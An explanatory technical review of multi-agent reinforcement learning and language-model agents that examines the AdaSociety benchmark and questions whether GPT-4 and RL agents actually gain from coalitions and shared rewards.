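# Testing whether language-model agents can use social structure in multi-agent games

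## Language-model agents, learned policies and social structure

In multi-agent games, several players act in one shared world, and what each earns depends on what the others do. Researchers use these games to study cooperation, bargaining and conflict among artificial players. For a long time, most of these players learned by trial and error from reward, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). Since about 2023, many have been language-model agents. In these programs, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses moves, makes plans or writes the code that plays the game.

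In some of these games, players have ties to one another. They may pool their earnings, pass on what they see, or take orders from another player. These ties make up the game's social structure, and a player that handles them well can earn far more than one that ignores them. In *AdaSociety*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a game around such ties and reported "limited effectiveness in leveraging social structures", both for GPT-4 agents and for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The strength of this evidence depends on what knowledge and abilities each player started with, and on what counts as using a tie.

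### Markov games

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed it as the setting for RL with more than one learner. It has five ingredients:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states S, where a state s describes the whole world at one moment (who stands where, who holds what);
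- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), the number that agent receives for the step.

A policy πᵢ maps what agent i has observed to what it does next, usually as a probability for each action. Agent i aims for a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is its reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

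Because each agent has its own reward function, the model can represent very different relations. Agents with identical reward functions are a team, and two agents whose rewards always sum to zero are pure opponents. Most of social life falls between these extremes, in general-sum games. These include social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

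Other learners make all this much harder. From where agent i sits, the world's response to its action aᵢ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum runs over everything they might do. The rules T stay fixed, but π₋ᵢ changes whenever the others learn, so the world seems to shift under the agent's feet. It can try to learn the others' policies too, or, in the cheaper option that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, treat them as noise in the environment.

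A player's score depends on its opponent. Littman trained players for a simple version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. One of them, trained against another learner of the same design, won 99.5% of its games against a player that moved at random and 76.3% against a player with hand-written rules. Littman then fixed its policy and trained a challenger solely to beat it. The original player won no games against the challenger, because its attack was deterministic and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Littman thought the 76.3% was also partly luck, because the player had happened to learn a defence that suited that particular opponent.

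Self-play is play among copies of one policy, or among policies trained together. Cross-play is play between policies developed separately, like Littman's learner and the hand-written player. Self-play partners have had all of training to adapt to each other's habits, so a good result in self-play may be weak evidence of how a policy would do with a stranger.

### Policies learned from reward

Three RL algorithms come up again and again as baselines, the standard against which researchers hold a language-model agent.

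Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays for a while. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the advantage A, which is how much better things went than expected. Then it makes the actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A large update on a small batch of experience can wreck a policy, so PPO watches the ratio r between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

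min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ).

With ε = 0.2, a usual choice, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing r below 0.8 or above 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative average is due to one task on which the unclipped version failed badly.

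MAPPO is the multi-agent version of PPO. PPO gets its expectations from a second network, the value function, which is used only during training. The value function can therefore be given the entire state, while each policy gets only what its own agent would observe. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found this simple method competitive with more elaborate ones on four sets of games. In the card game Hanabi with five players, it averaged 23.04 points out of a possible 25, against 20.75 when the value function had only local information. But the agents shared a single reward in all four sets, so the results don't show how MAPPO performs when agents' interests diverge, which is when social structure is interesting.

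By contrast, *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) presents a value-based method for one-player Atari games. Value-based methods learn q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step, the learner moves its estimate towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of the best next action. To play, it picks the action with the highest value. Rainbow adds six refinements to DQN, an earlier learner of this type, and none of them concerns other players. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaying experiences more often when there is more left to learn from them and counting rewards over several steps at a time accounted for much of the improvement.

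In their standard form, all three begin with no knowledge of the game. Their networks start from random weights, and DQN chooses its first moves uniformly at random. Such a learner must discover by chance anything it comes to know about hammers or partners. According to Hessel and colleagues, the main weakness of exploring by random moves is that it rarely finds courses of action that extend far into the future. Cooperation often requires such a course of action, because several players must each do several things before anyone is better off. However, these methods can practise for millions of steps, and the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still describes RL and self-play as effective wherever rewards, legal actions and repeated access to the game are available.

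### Four ways a language model can play

A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about trade, teamwork and betrayal, and possibly about the very game it is being tested on. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, regard this possible familiarity as a serious problem for tests that use classic games. The model plays through a harness, the code that describes the game to the model, keeps its memory and carries out its choices. Designs differ mainly in how they divide the work between the model and the harness.

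In the most direct design, the model chooses every move. The harness describes the position in words, and the model answers with an action. This was the dominant approach for board and card games as of *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), which lists frequent illegal moves and shallow strategy among the approach's faults. Early comparisons with RL had mixed results. Feng and colleagues cite a language-model agent that beat RL players at Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game, and models that did worse than RL players at Guandan, a Chinese card game played with partners. Small changes in the wording of the instructions could change how the models played.

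In another design, the model only plans and hand-written code carries out the plan, as in the GPT-4 agent of Huang and colleagues. Its harness converts the visible part of the map and the current ties into text, adds the rules of the game, and prompts the model for a high-level plan. Functions written by the researchers then break the plan into single steps, and a monitor prompts it for a new plan if the old one proves impossible. This division makes sense because finding a path across a grid is easy for ordinary code and was awkward for GPT-4, but it also means that any score partly reflects the researchers' code.

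A language model can also write a program that maps observations to actions and then plays without further calls to the model. *AutoHarness* (2026) traces this line of work to robot control and to Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stored working code in a library. Its own method refines code over many rounds of feedback from the game, but the resulting player still includes a language model. In the related method of *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, the model writes the rules of the game as code and a search algorithm looks for good moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, in nine of ten games. One attraction of programs that play the game directly is that people can read them and find any code that treats a partner differently from a stranger.

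Finally, researchers can train the language model's weights by RL, which makes it less distinct from policies trained with PPO and related methods. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) illustrates the usual order of training in one-player browser games. A small model first imitated 31,626 replies from a much larger one, then practised on 395 games with the score as its reward. Rewarding whole episodes brought no clear improvement, so the researchers switched to crediting each reply separately. For multi-agent games, Feng and colleagues describe models that improved at bargaining through self-play. They also describe agents for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, in which RL adjusted only the probabilities over a set of candidate actions. A model trained in these ways has already practised the game, so a fair comparison has to count its training as well as the baseline's.

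### Two carpenters and two miners

Social structure is the set of ties among agents that determine who shares reward, information or authority with whom. In a Markov game, sharing reward changes the reward functions Rᵢ and sharing information changes what each agent observes, but none of these ties changes the physical rules. The simplest case is a coalition, a group of agents that split their rewards by an agreed rule. Under an equal split, each member of a coalition of k agents receives 1/k of the members' total reward.

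An example with values from the easier version of Huang and colleagues' game shows the effect. A unit of wood or stone is worth 1, and one of each makes a hammer. Two carpenters can make hammers, but each can carry only one at a time. Two miners can carry any number of hammers but cannot carry wood or stone, so they cannot make hammers. A hammer is worth 5 to the carpenter who holds it and 10 to a miner. Suppose the map holds ten units of wood and ten of stone, the carpenters divide them evenly, and there is time to use everything.

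| Ties | What the carpenters do | Each carpenter | Each miner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep one hammer each and the spare material | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| None | Give every hammer to a miner | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| All four share equally | Keep one hammer each and the spare material | 6.5 | 6.5 | 26 |
| All four share equally | Give every hammer to a miner | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Without ties, a carpenter who hands over a hammer loses 5 and gets nothing back, so a self-interested carpenter keeps it and production stops at two. When the four share income, the same hammer adds 2.50 to the carpenter's income if a miner has it but only 1.25 if the carpenter keeps it, so a self-interested carpenter hands it over. The carpenters benefit only if the agents act on the tie. In the third row, the agents have the tie but behave as if they did not, and the carpenters end up worse off than they were without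 it.

The result also depends on who joins whom. Two pairs, each with one carpenter and one miner, do as well as the group of four, with 25 each. If the carpenters pair up with each other and leave the miners to themselves, everyone gets the result in the first row.

### Three abilities and the gain from structure

The example involves three separate skills. The first is playing well within a given structure, as when the four share and the carpenters hand over their hammers. The second is adjusting when the structure changes. If the sharing stops halfway through, a carpenter should notice and start keeping its hammer again. The third is building a useful structure, which for a carpenter means finding a miner and agreeing on a split. Huang and colleagues have separate mini-games for ties that the rules impose and ties that the agents form themselves.

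An agent can have one of these skills and lack the others. In the mini-game where agents choose their own groups, Rainbow often formed large groups but still earned little, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's limits as a learner. This roughly matches the third row of the table. Similarly, a policy that has practised only under sharing could play perfectly there and keep giving its hammers away after the sharing has ended.

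Suppose a test reports that four agents earned 90 of a possible 100 under equal sharing. This score alone doesn't show that the agents used the tie. As the second row suggests, agents that give hammers to anyone who can carry them would earn the same 90 with no ties at all. The score might also depend on hand-written code that walks the shortest path to the stone, or on a prompt that explains what miners are for. Nor does it show whether the agents can adjust to changed ties or build their own, since the ties never changed and the agents never chose them. A team that earns 40 with sharing and 15 without provides much better evidence that it is using its social structure, despite its lower score.

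These teams differ in their gain from structure, which is how much better a method does with a given social structure than without it. The gain is 25 for the clumsy team and 0 for the indiscriminate givers. Both sides of the comparison use the same model, harness and game, so skill at walking and gathering largely cancels out. The gain needs to be measured for both individuals and the group. Between the first and third rows of the table, each miner gains 6.5 and each carpenter loses 6.5, while the total stays at 26. Measuring only the miners would show a large gain from a tie that changed nobody's behaviour.

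## AdaSociety: a game in which agents can change their ties

AdaSociety is a grid world in which agents gather materials, make tools and decide whom to share with. Huang and colleagues presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They compared it with ten earlier environments, including Melting Pot and Overcooked. Three had worlds that grow as players progress, and one had ties that players could change, but none had both.

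### The map and the crafting tree

The map is a grid, with crafting spots and natural resources such as wood and stone at random places. An agent that stands on the right spot with one unit of wood and one of stone can turn them into a hammer. The full game has 15 resources and 9 recipes, which form a tree. A hammer lets its holder see and collect coal. Coal and wood make a torch, which reveals iron, and iron and coal make steel. The most valuable item is a totem, which is worth 1,000, compared with 1 for a unit of wood, and is made from two gems, a piece of pottery and a unit of steel. RL agents are given no description of this tree and have to discover it by playing.

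Agents differ in what they can carry and in what they value. Agent i earns

Rᵢ(ρ) = mᵢ(ρ) · hᵢ(ρ) · r(ρ)

from resource ρ, where m is the number of units it holds, h is its own preference for that resource and r is the resource's basic value. The limits on carrying turn agents into specialists. An agent that cannot hold a hammer, for instance, will never see coal.

Each agent sees only the cells near it, and it sees its own inventory but not those of other agents. It can move, pick up and drop items, craft, and send messages, but it can't hand an item directly to another agent. To give a miner a hammer, a carpenter must drop it on the ground, where any agent able to carry it can take it.

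### Ties as a graph

Agents also have social actions, which create and break ties. AdaSociety stores the ties as a multi-layer directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. The bottom layer has a node for each agent, and the next layer has a node for each group. Further layers can hold groups of groups, such as a company made up of project teams, which are made up of employees. For each layer, a matrix A records the arrows, where Aᵢⱼ is nonzero if node i connects to node j. Other matrices record which agents belong to which groups.

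In the mini-games, agents share observations through arrows between them and reward through arrows to group nodes. Sharing follows the arrow's direction, so if agent i connects to agent j but j does not connect back, i gives j its information or reward and gets nothing in return.

Agents can see one another's ties but not one another's inventories. Huang and colleagues gave their RL policies one network to process the map and another to process the graph of ties, so a policy has the information it needs to treat a partner differently from a stranger.

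### A game that grows

In an ordinary Markov game, the states, actions, transition function and rewards stay the same from start to finish. Huang and colleagues add a rule β that takes the current state and joint action and returns the game for the next step:

β(sₜ, aₜ) = (Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁, Tₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁).

The sets of states and actions may grow but never shrink, so Sₜ ⊆ Sₜ₊₁ ⊆ S_w, where S_w contains every state the environment can produce. For example, crafting the first hammer adds states in which an agent holds coal and actions for picking coal up and dropping it, and coal then starts to bring reward.

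Because S_w limits the growth, one could also write the game as a single large Markov game in which most actions do nothing at first. The growth matters more for learning than for the mathematics, because a policy gets no training data about coal until it has made a hammer.

A mini-game called Exploration includes all 15 resources and lets agents change their ties at any step. PPO earned 17.4% of the best computed reward, MAPPO 4.2% and Rainbow 0.5%. According to Huang and colleagues, these methods explored only the early part of the tree.

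### The Easy and Hard tasks

The remaining mini-games use a small part of the tree and come in two versions. The Easy task has a map of seven by seven cells, two carpenters, two miners and the same values as the example above. The hammer is its only product, so its world hardly grows.

The Hard task has four carpenters and four miners on a map of fifteen by fifteen. A hammer is now worth 5 to everyone, a unit of coal 10, a unit of iron 20 and a torch 30. Carpenters can hold one hammer and no coal. Miners can hold one torch and no stone or iron. To get at the valuable goods, the two types have to supply each other:

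1. A carpenter makes a hammer and drops it.
2. A miner picks up the hammer, which lets it gather coal, and makes a torch from coal and wood.
3. The miner drops the torch.
4. A carpenter picks up the torch, which lets it gather iron.

Without help, a carpenter can never own more than wood, stone and one hammer, and a miner can gather only wood.

### Imposed, chosen and negotiated ties

In the Social Structure mini-game, the rules set the agents' ties. Huang and colleagues tested five arrangements: isolated agents, agents that share observations but not reward, separate groups, overlapping groups, and groups whose members have unequal weights in the reward split. To see whether agents adjust when their ties change, they also tested a dynamic version that starts with the unequally weighted groups, then switches to separate groups at step 30 and overlapping groups at step 60.

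In Contract, agents choose their own groups but can't set the terms. They take turns, in a random order, to pick one group each. With N agents this lasts cN steps, where c is the number of rounds, so if c is more than 1, an agent can respond to what others have picked. Then the agents go out onto the map, and each group divides its income equally.

In Negotiation, agents also decide the terms. When two agents have each asked to deal with the other, they take turns to propose a split, accept the latest proposal or walk away. If they agree, they become a group, and either of them then represents the whole group in talks with outsiders.

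When a group takes in a new member, the shares multiply. Suppose a carpenter and a miner have agreed on 60% for the carpenter and 40% for the miner. The carpenter then bargains with a second miner, and they settle on 70% for the existing group and 30% for the newcomer. The new shares are:

- carpenter: 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42;
- first miner: 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28;
- second miner: 0.30.

The first miner's share has fallen from 40% to 28% in a deal its partner made, and the published rules don't mention a vote. The miner earns more than before only if the newcomer raises the group's total income by more than 43%. To negotiate well here, an agent has to estimate what a new member will add and what its own partner might later agree to on its behalf.

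### How the benchmark keeps score

The main score is normalised reward, the average individual reward divided by that of a computed best solution. Huang and colleagues find this solution by working out which crafts would yield the most value if one planner had every agent's skills and could eventually collect every natural resource. The calculation ignores walking distances and the time limit, so even excellent players may score below 1.

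Fairness is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

F = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The fairness score F equals 1 if all N agents earn the same. In the example of two carpenters and two miners, F is 0.5 when the carpenters keep their hammers and earn 13 each while the miners earn nothing. It is also 0.5 when the carpenters give every hammer away and the miners earn 50 each. F therefore has to be read alongside total earnings, which are 26 in the first case and 100 in the second.

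Completion rate is the number of times agents carried out a recipe divided by the number in the best solution. Hammers and torches have separate rates, and the torch rate is especially informative because a miner must get a carpenter's hammer before anyone can make a torch. Group degree is the average or maximum number of agents attached to a group. It measures how much agents band together, but not whether they gain from it.

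### Imposed groups help

Huang and colleagues trained PPO, MAPPO, Rainbow and recurrent PPO, a version of PPO with memory. In Social Structure, these methods did much better when the rules put agents into groups. The results are shown as learning curves without printed values, so only rough comparisons are possible. The vertical scale ends at 0.12 for isolated agents and at 0.35 for separate groups, which suggests that the best learners earned two or three times as much in groups. Dividing income equally cannot raise the average by itself, so the agents in groups must have produced more. The scale also ends at 0.12 for agents that shared observations but not reward, so sharing observations alone seems to have made little difference.

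This comes close to measuring the gain from structure, and for these RL methods the gain looks large. However, results varied widely when agents were in groups, and Huang and colleagues conclude that current algorithms struggle to learn stable policies in that setting.

The dynamic version is harder to interpret. The PPO agents' income at first resembled that of agents in permanently unequal groups, then fell towards that of agents in overlapping groups. PPO and recurrent PPO did about equally well, MAPPO somewhat worse and Rainbow worst. But the switches came at the same steps and in the same order every time. A policy with memory could have learned this schedule without using the ties, so a good score is only weak evidence that a policy would adapt to an unexpected change.

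### Chosen groups do not

The ordinary RL methods did badly when agents had to form their own groups. The table gives each method's normalised reward in Contract and Negotiation and, in brackets, how many million game steps it took to converge. The last column shows a curriculum learner, a version of recurrent PPO that is trained in stages.

| Mini-game and task | PPO | Recurrent PPO | MAPPO | Rainbow | Curriculum |
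|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, Easy | 0.229 (0.8) | 0.228 (6.0) | 0.227 (1.2) | 0.199 (25) | 0.914 (112) |
| Contract, Hard | 0.115 (0.56) | 0.115 (1.0) | 0.114 (0.94) | 0.087 (37) | 0.277 (78) |
| Negotiation, Easy | 0.228 (0.47) | 0.228 (2.4) | 0.215 (1.8) | 0.197 (42) | 0.354 (14) |
| Negotiation, Hard | 0.109 (2.3) | 0.111 (0.49) | 0.095 (4.4) | 0.091 (53) | 0.195 (15) |

All of them learned something, since agents that moved at random scored 0.005 or less. But PPO's score on the Easy task was almost the same in Contract as in Negotiation, although the rules for forming groups are completely different. We would expect this if its agents were ignoring those rules and working alone. The other measures support this explanation. In Negotiation, Huang and colleagues found that most of the ordinary RL agents stayed out of groups, made few hammers and never made a torch. On the Hard task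 in Contract, PPO scored 0.115, which is also about the top of the scale for isolated agents. If those isolated agents played on the Hard map, as the GPT-4 agent did in Social Structure, then being free to form groups did little or nothing to raise PPO's score.

More training would probably not have helped. The PPO runs were short because the agents had stopped improving, and Rainbow did worse with 25 to 53 million steps. MAPPO, which had done well in games where all agents share one reward, had no advantage over PPO here. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning one good value function for agents with such different abilities.

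### Why giving a hammer away is hard to learn

The good outcome requires two changes in behaviour, and either change alone lowers a carpenter's income. In the earlier example, each carpenter's income fell from 13 to 6.5 if the carpenters only shared and to nothing if they only gave, but rose to 25 if they did both.

Early in training, few agents share income and a dropped hammer may lie on the ground unused. Dropping one therefore usually turns out worse than expected, and PPO makes it rarer. Once carpenters have stopped dropping hammers, miners have nothing to contribute, and a carpenter that joins a group with them loses half its income, so joining groups also becomes rarer. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a local equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by making a small change on its own.

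Even a carpenter with spare material has this problem. It can drop a hammer worth 5 and make another from one unit of wood and one of stone, so its net loss is only 2. If all four agents share equally and a miner picks up the hammer, the group gains 8 and the carpenter's share is 2. But the carpenter loses 5 at once, while the gain depends on several later actions, some by another agent.

Bargaining adds another obstacle because each side can try to claim a larger share, and if the talks fail, no agreement makes a gift worthwhile. Carpenters had the stronger position because they can make hammers without miners, while miners need carpenters to make any. With every method tested, the carpenters ended the talks with a larger combined share than the miners.

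### A curriculum that starts with sharing

The curriculum learner avoids the trap by practising the two changes one at a time. Huang and colleagues first put all agents into the same group, where a gift that raises the group's income also raises the giver's. Next, they assign each agent to a set group with probability p and to a random group otherwise. They lower p as training continues, so the agents experience increasingly varied groupings. The agents control only what they do on the map until the last stage, when they also choose their own ties.

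By then, an agent that joins a group is likely to have partners that already know how to share tools. Joining therefore pays from the start, and the learner has only one new thing to discover. The group rewards in Contract at the end of each stage show how this went:

| Task | Everyone in one group | Increasingly random groups | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.975 | 0.344 | 0.914 |
| Hard | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.277 |

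On the Easy task, the method very nearly solved the game when sharing was already in place, and it did almost as well when the agents had to arrange the sharing themselves. On the Hard task, it scored 0.647 when the agents were in a common group. When the same agents later chose their own ties, they scored only 0.277 and did not return to their earlier level.

Huang and colleagues suspect that in the middle stage the learner forgets some of the cooperation it learned at the beginning. That is plausible for the Hard task, but the low scores in the middle column don't prove it. Random grouping often leaves a carpenter without a miner, or the reverse, in which case even a perfect player has little to gain from giving. The recovery to 0.914 on the Easy task also suggests that the skill had survived there, or at least was easy to relearn. Putting the agents back into a common group straight after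 the middle stage would test whether they had forgotten it. If they again scored close to 0.647 on the Hard task, the problem would be choosing groups; otherwise, they would have forgotten how to cooperate.

The score of 0.914 is also an average, so it doesn't show how the rewards were divided. The agents in Contract-Easy settled into a stable group of three, which left one of the four outside. If the outsider in the earlier example had been a miner, the other three could still have earned the full 100 between them, because one miner can carry any number of hammers. The average score would then have been perfect even though the excluded miner earned nothing.

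The curriculum helped less in Negotiation, where its agents scored 0.354 on the Easy task and 0.195 on the Hard one. Still, they formed larger groups than the ordinary methods' agents, divided income more fairly and managed to make torches.

The curriculum results show that RL can learn to build useful ties in this game, at least in the simplest case. But the learner relied on help from the researchers, who knew that a common group would make cooperation worthwhile and arranged the training so that the learner would discover this before it could choose whether to join one. The ordinary RL methods had no such help. The GPT-4 agent, which beat the curriculum learner everywhere except in Contract-Easy, had a different kind of help in its instructions.

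### A planner that redesigns the teams

Researchers have since used AdaSociety to test whether someone outside the group could arrange the ties better. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a planner trained by RL to arrange them. Their version has four agents on an 8×8 grid. Each agent has one of four types, which determines the basic resource it can produce and the different one it can store. It earns a reward for storing only if a teammate's type can produce what it stores. Larger teams are more likely to contain the right partners, but a team of x members incurs a penalty of 0.05(x − 1) per step. An episode lasts 50 steps, and from step 5 onwards the planner chooses among 14 team structures every 10 steps.

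The game assigns agents' types at random, and the planner, which cannot see them, has to infer them from behaviour. Zhang and colleagues train a model that estimates each agent's type from whole episodes and predicts what the agents will do next. A second network learns to produce the same estimates from the part of an episode seen so far. The planner uses these estimates to choose teams, and it trains with PPO both in the real game and in episodes that the model simulates.

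This planner ended with a higher group reward than the other RL planners and reached a target score in fewer training steps. The model's guesses mostly matched the true types. Late in an episode, it could often predict an agent's next move from earlier events without working out the agent's type. When Zhang and colleagues trained the guessing network only on the opening positions, where this shortcut is unavailable, it told the types apart more clearly.

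The experiment used no language models, and its agents never chose their own teams. It also compared planners only with one another, not with a run in which the teams stayed fixed, so the results show which planner was best but not how much the agents gained from having their teams redesigned.

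## GPT-4 in AdaSociety: high scores that leave the question open

GPT-4 played AdaSociety without practice and earned roughly four to six times as much as the best ordinary RL method in Contract and Negotiation. But it had detailed instructions, and some of its best results came when its agents had formed almost no coalitions.

### A menu of four plans

Huang and colleagues ran a separate GPT-4 agent for each player. At each decision, GPT-4 read a text description of the situation and replied with a few sentences of reasoning and one plan. In the Hard task, a carpenter had four plans to choose from:

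- gather up to ten units of wood, stone, iron or torches;
- craft one hammer;
- explore the map;
- drop a hammer.

Hand-written code then carried out the plan. "Explore" meant walking at random, so GPT-4 didn't even pick a direction.

This menu makes the social problem much easier. An RL agent chooses one small action at a time, and until it learns to, it will seldom drop a hammer where a miner can use it. For GPT-4, dropping a hammer was one of four options, and the option's description included the reason that some agents can carry only one.

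Before work on the map began, GPT-4 chose its ties from similar menus of the moves allowed in Contract and Negotiation. In Negotiation, shares had to be multiples of ten per cent.

Each agent took about five seconds per step, and Huang and colleagues ran each task three times. The table shows the average normalised rewards and their standard deviations alongside the RL results from the previous section.

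| Mini-game and task | GPT-4 | Best ordinary RL method | Curriculum learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Structure, Hard | 0.789 ± 0.044 | no printed score | no printed score |
| Contract, Easy | 0.843 ± 0.131 | 0.229 | 0.914 |
| Contract, Hard | 0.650 ± 0.172 | 0.115 | 0.277 |
| Negotiation, Easy | 0.873 ± 0.112 | 0.228 | 0.354 |
| Negotiation, Hard | 0.686 ± 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.195 |

Only the curriculum learner in Contract-Easy did better than GPT-4. Three runs are very few, but GPT-4's lead on the other three tasks with printed RL scores is much larger than the differences between runs.

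The Social Structure score is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues don't say which group arrangement GPT-4 played under. Their sample prompt is for the dynamic version, in which the groups change at steps 30 and 60. The chart of RL results for that version goes no higher than 0.40, about half of GPT-4's score. But the prompt describes an equal split within each coalition, while the dynamic version starts with unequal shares. If GPT-4 did play that version, its instructions were wrong for the first 30 steps. The paper also gives no GPT-4 score for fixed groups, so we can't tell how well the agents adjusted when their ties changed.

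### Can both the abstract and the scores be right?

In the body of the paper, Huang and colleagues call GPT-4's performance "outstanding" and credit the model's common sense and social intelligence. In the abstract, they say that both RL and language-model methods show "limited effectiveness in leveraging social structures to enhance performance". There are two ways to reconcile these seemingly contradictory statements.

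One reading of "limited" is that GPT-4 fell short of the best solution. It missed by between 13% and 35%, which is a real shortfall, though even excellent players may score below 1. Huang and colleagues blame hallucinations, limits on how much text the model can take in, and randomness in its output. None of these has much to do with social ties. An agent that forgets it has no stone will lose income in any coalition or on its own.

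The other is to take "leveraging" literally, as a claim about how much the ties added. Measuring that gain requires a baseline without ties, and Huang and colleagues report no run in which GPT-4 agents played in isolation. They did run isolated RL agents, so the charts for imposed groups give some evidence of the gain for RL. GPT-4's 0.873 in Negotiation-Easy could include a large gain from structure or none, so the abstract may be right about language-model agents, but the scores don't establish it.

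### What GPT-4 was given to read

RL agents in AdaSociety start without the crafting tree, and each knows only its own skills. The GPT-4 agents started with both recipes, the value of every item and a description of what carpenters and miners can carry. In the prompt for Social Structure, Huang and colleagues also gave the model the conclusion that players in the same coalition "need to cooperate" because carpenters and miners differ.

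The prompts also contained worked examples, a common technique called few-shot prompting. Each example describes a situation and gives a sample answer with reasoning. Several show the moves that matter most in these games.

In one example for Social Structure, a carpenter holds a hammer, some wood and some stone, and its coalition includes two miners who can carry many hammers. The sample answer is to drop the hammer for the miners and craft another later, a step the ordinary RL methods failed to learn.

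In the example for choosing a group in Contract, all eight players are in Coalition 0 and the other seven coalitions are empty. It is a carpenter's turn, and in the sample reasoning the carpenter chooses Coalition 0 because miners can hold more hammers and are already there.

For Negotiation, the examples cover most of a simple bargaining strategy. A carpenter opens talks with a miner and offers it 60%. If that miner is busy, the carpenter approaches another. When a miner offers the carpenter 60%, it accepts. Some of the reasoning in the examples is faulty. The sample carpenter believes that miners value hammers more and carpenters value torches more, although the same prompt lists identical values for both.

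GPT-4 would struggle to play at all without the rules, and an RL agent also gets a kind of instruction, from millions of steps of practice. The examples give more help than the rules because they show what a good player would do under those rules.

### Eight players, one coalition

In all three runs of Contract-Hard, the eight GPT-4 agents ended up in one coalition, as in the example. In all three runs of Contract-Easy, the four agents did the same.

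The example probably influenced the agents, but this is an inference. They also have a good reason to join a large mixed group. Because the agents choose in turn, once a carpenter and a miner have picked the same coalition, every later player can see that both skills are available there, so the group may grow even without the example.

However, with two carpenters and two miners, two mixed pairs can earn as much as a single coalition of four. Agents that worked only from the rules might sometimes have formed several mixed groups, but these agents never did. Six runs with copies of one model can't distinguish between the two explanations, and Huang and colleagues don't report any runs without the example.

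The agents' perfect fairness score in Contract doesn't show whether they can use social structure either. When all players belong to one coalition that divides its income equally, they all earn the same amount, however well or badly they play.

### High rewards with hardly any coalitions

GPT-4 got its highest score, 0.873, in Negotiation-Easy, where it also formed its smallest groups, with an average group degree of 1.17. Group degree appears to be the number of members in a group, since it was 8 in Contract-Hard with eight players. An agent on its own would then count as 1. The Negotiation prompt fits this reading because it lists players without partners as groups of one.

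Across the three runs of Negotiation-Easy, the largest group's degree had a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The only three whole numbers that give these values are 1, 1 and 2. So it seems that nobody formed a coalition in two of the runs, and the largest coalition in the third was a pair. This doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that GPT-4 agents could "swiftly form alliances" through negotiation or contract.

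The example with ten units of wood and ten of stone suggests how agents without coalitions could earn 87% of the best possible reward. If nobody shares income, each carpenter could make five hammers, drop four for the miners and keep the last. The carpenters would earn 5 each and the miners 40 each, for a total of 90 out of a possible 100, with a fairness score of 0.61. GPT-4's agents scored fairly close to this, with a normalised reward of 0.87 and a fairness score of 0.70. If the carpenters had instead kept one hammer each and stopped, the total would have been 26, close to what PPO achieved.

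So GPT-4's carpenters were probably giving hammers to miners who owed them nothing in return. A likely cause is the prompt, which told the agent to check its inventory before crafting a tool and discard any tools above its carrying limit. A carpenter that already holds a hammer will therefore drop it before making another, whether or not it has a partner. The worked examples for this stage include carpenters that drop a hammer because a miner from their own coalition is nearby. But none includes a carpenter without a coalition, so GPT-4 had no example of when to keep the hammer.

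This habit helps the group a great deal, but it is a mistake for the carpenter because the prompt also told it to maximize its own reward. The carpenter loses 2 on every hammer it drops and replaces, and without a coalition it gets nothing back. The main score is an average over all players, so the habit raises it and the carpenter's loss doesn't show.

The group sizes are somewhat uncertain. If the degree in Negotiation counted links between partners instead of members, a degree of 1 would mean a pair, and coalitions could explain the high reward after all. The fairness score makes this less likely. Two mixed pairs that earned equal amounts and split them 60–40, as in the worked examples, would have a fairness score of 0.90. To score 0.70, they would have needed 80–20 splits.

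### An accidental comparison

The Contract and Negotiation mini-games used the same prompts for the work on the map but differed in how agents formed ties, and the GPT-4 agents ended up with very different ties in each. Comparing the two therefore comes close to the missing test of what coalitions added. The table gives the size of the largest coalition in each run, inferred from the means and standard deviations, and the completion rates for hammers and torches.

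| Mini-game and task | Largest coalition in the three runs | Hammers completed | Torches completed | Fairness | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, Easy | 4, 4, 4 | 0.93 | – | 1.00 | 0.843 |
| Negotiation, Easy | 1, 1, 2 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.873 |
| Contract, Hard | 8, 8, 8 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.650 |
| Negotiation, Hard | 3, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.686 |

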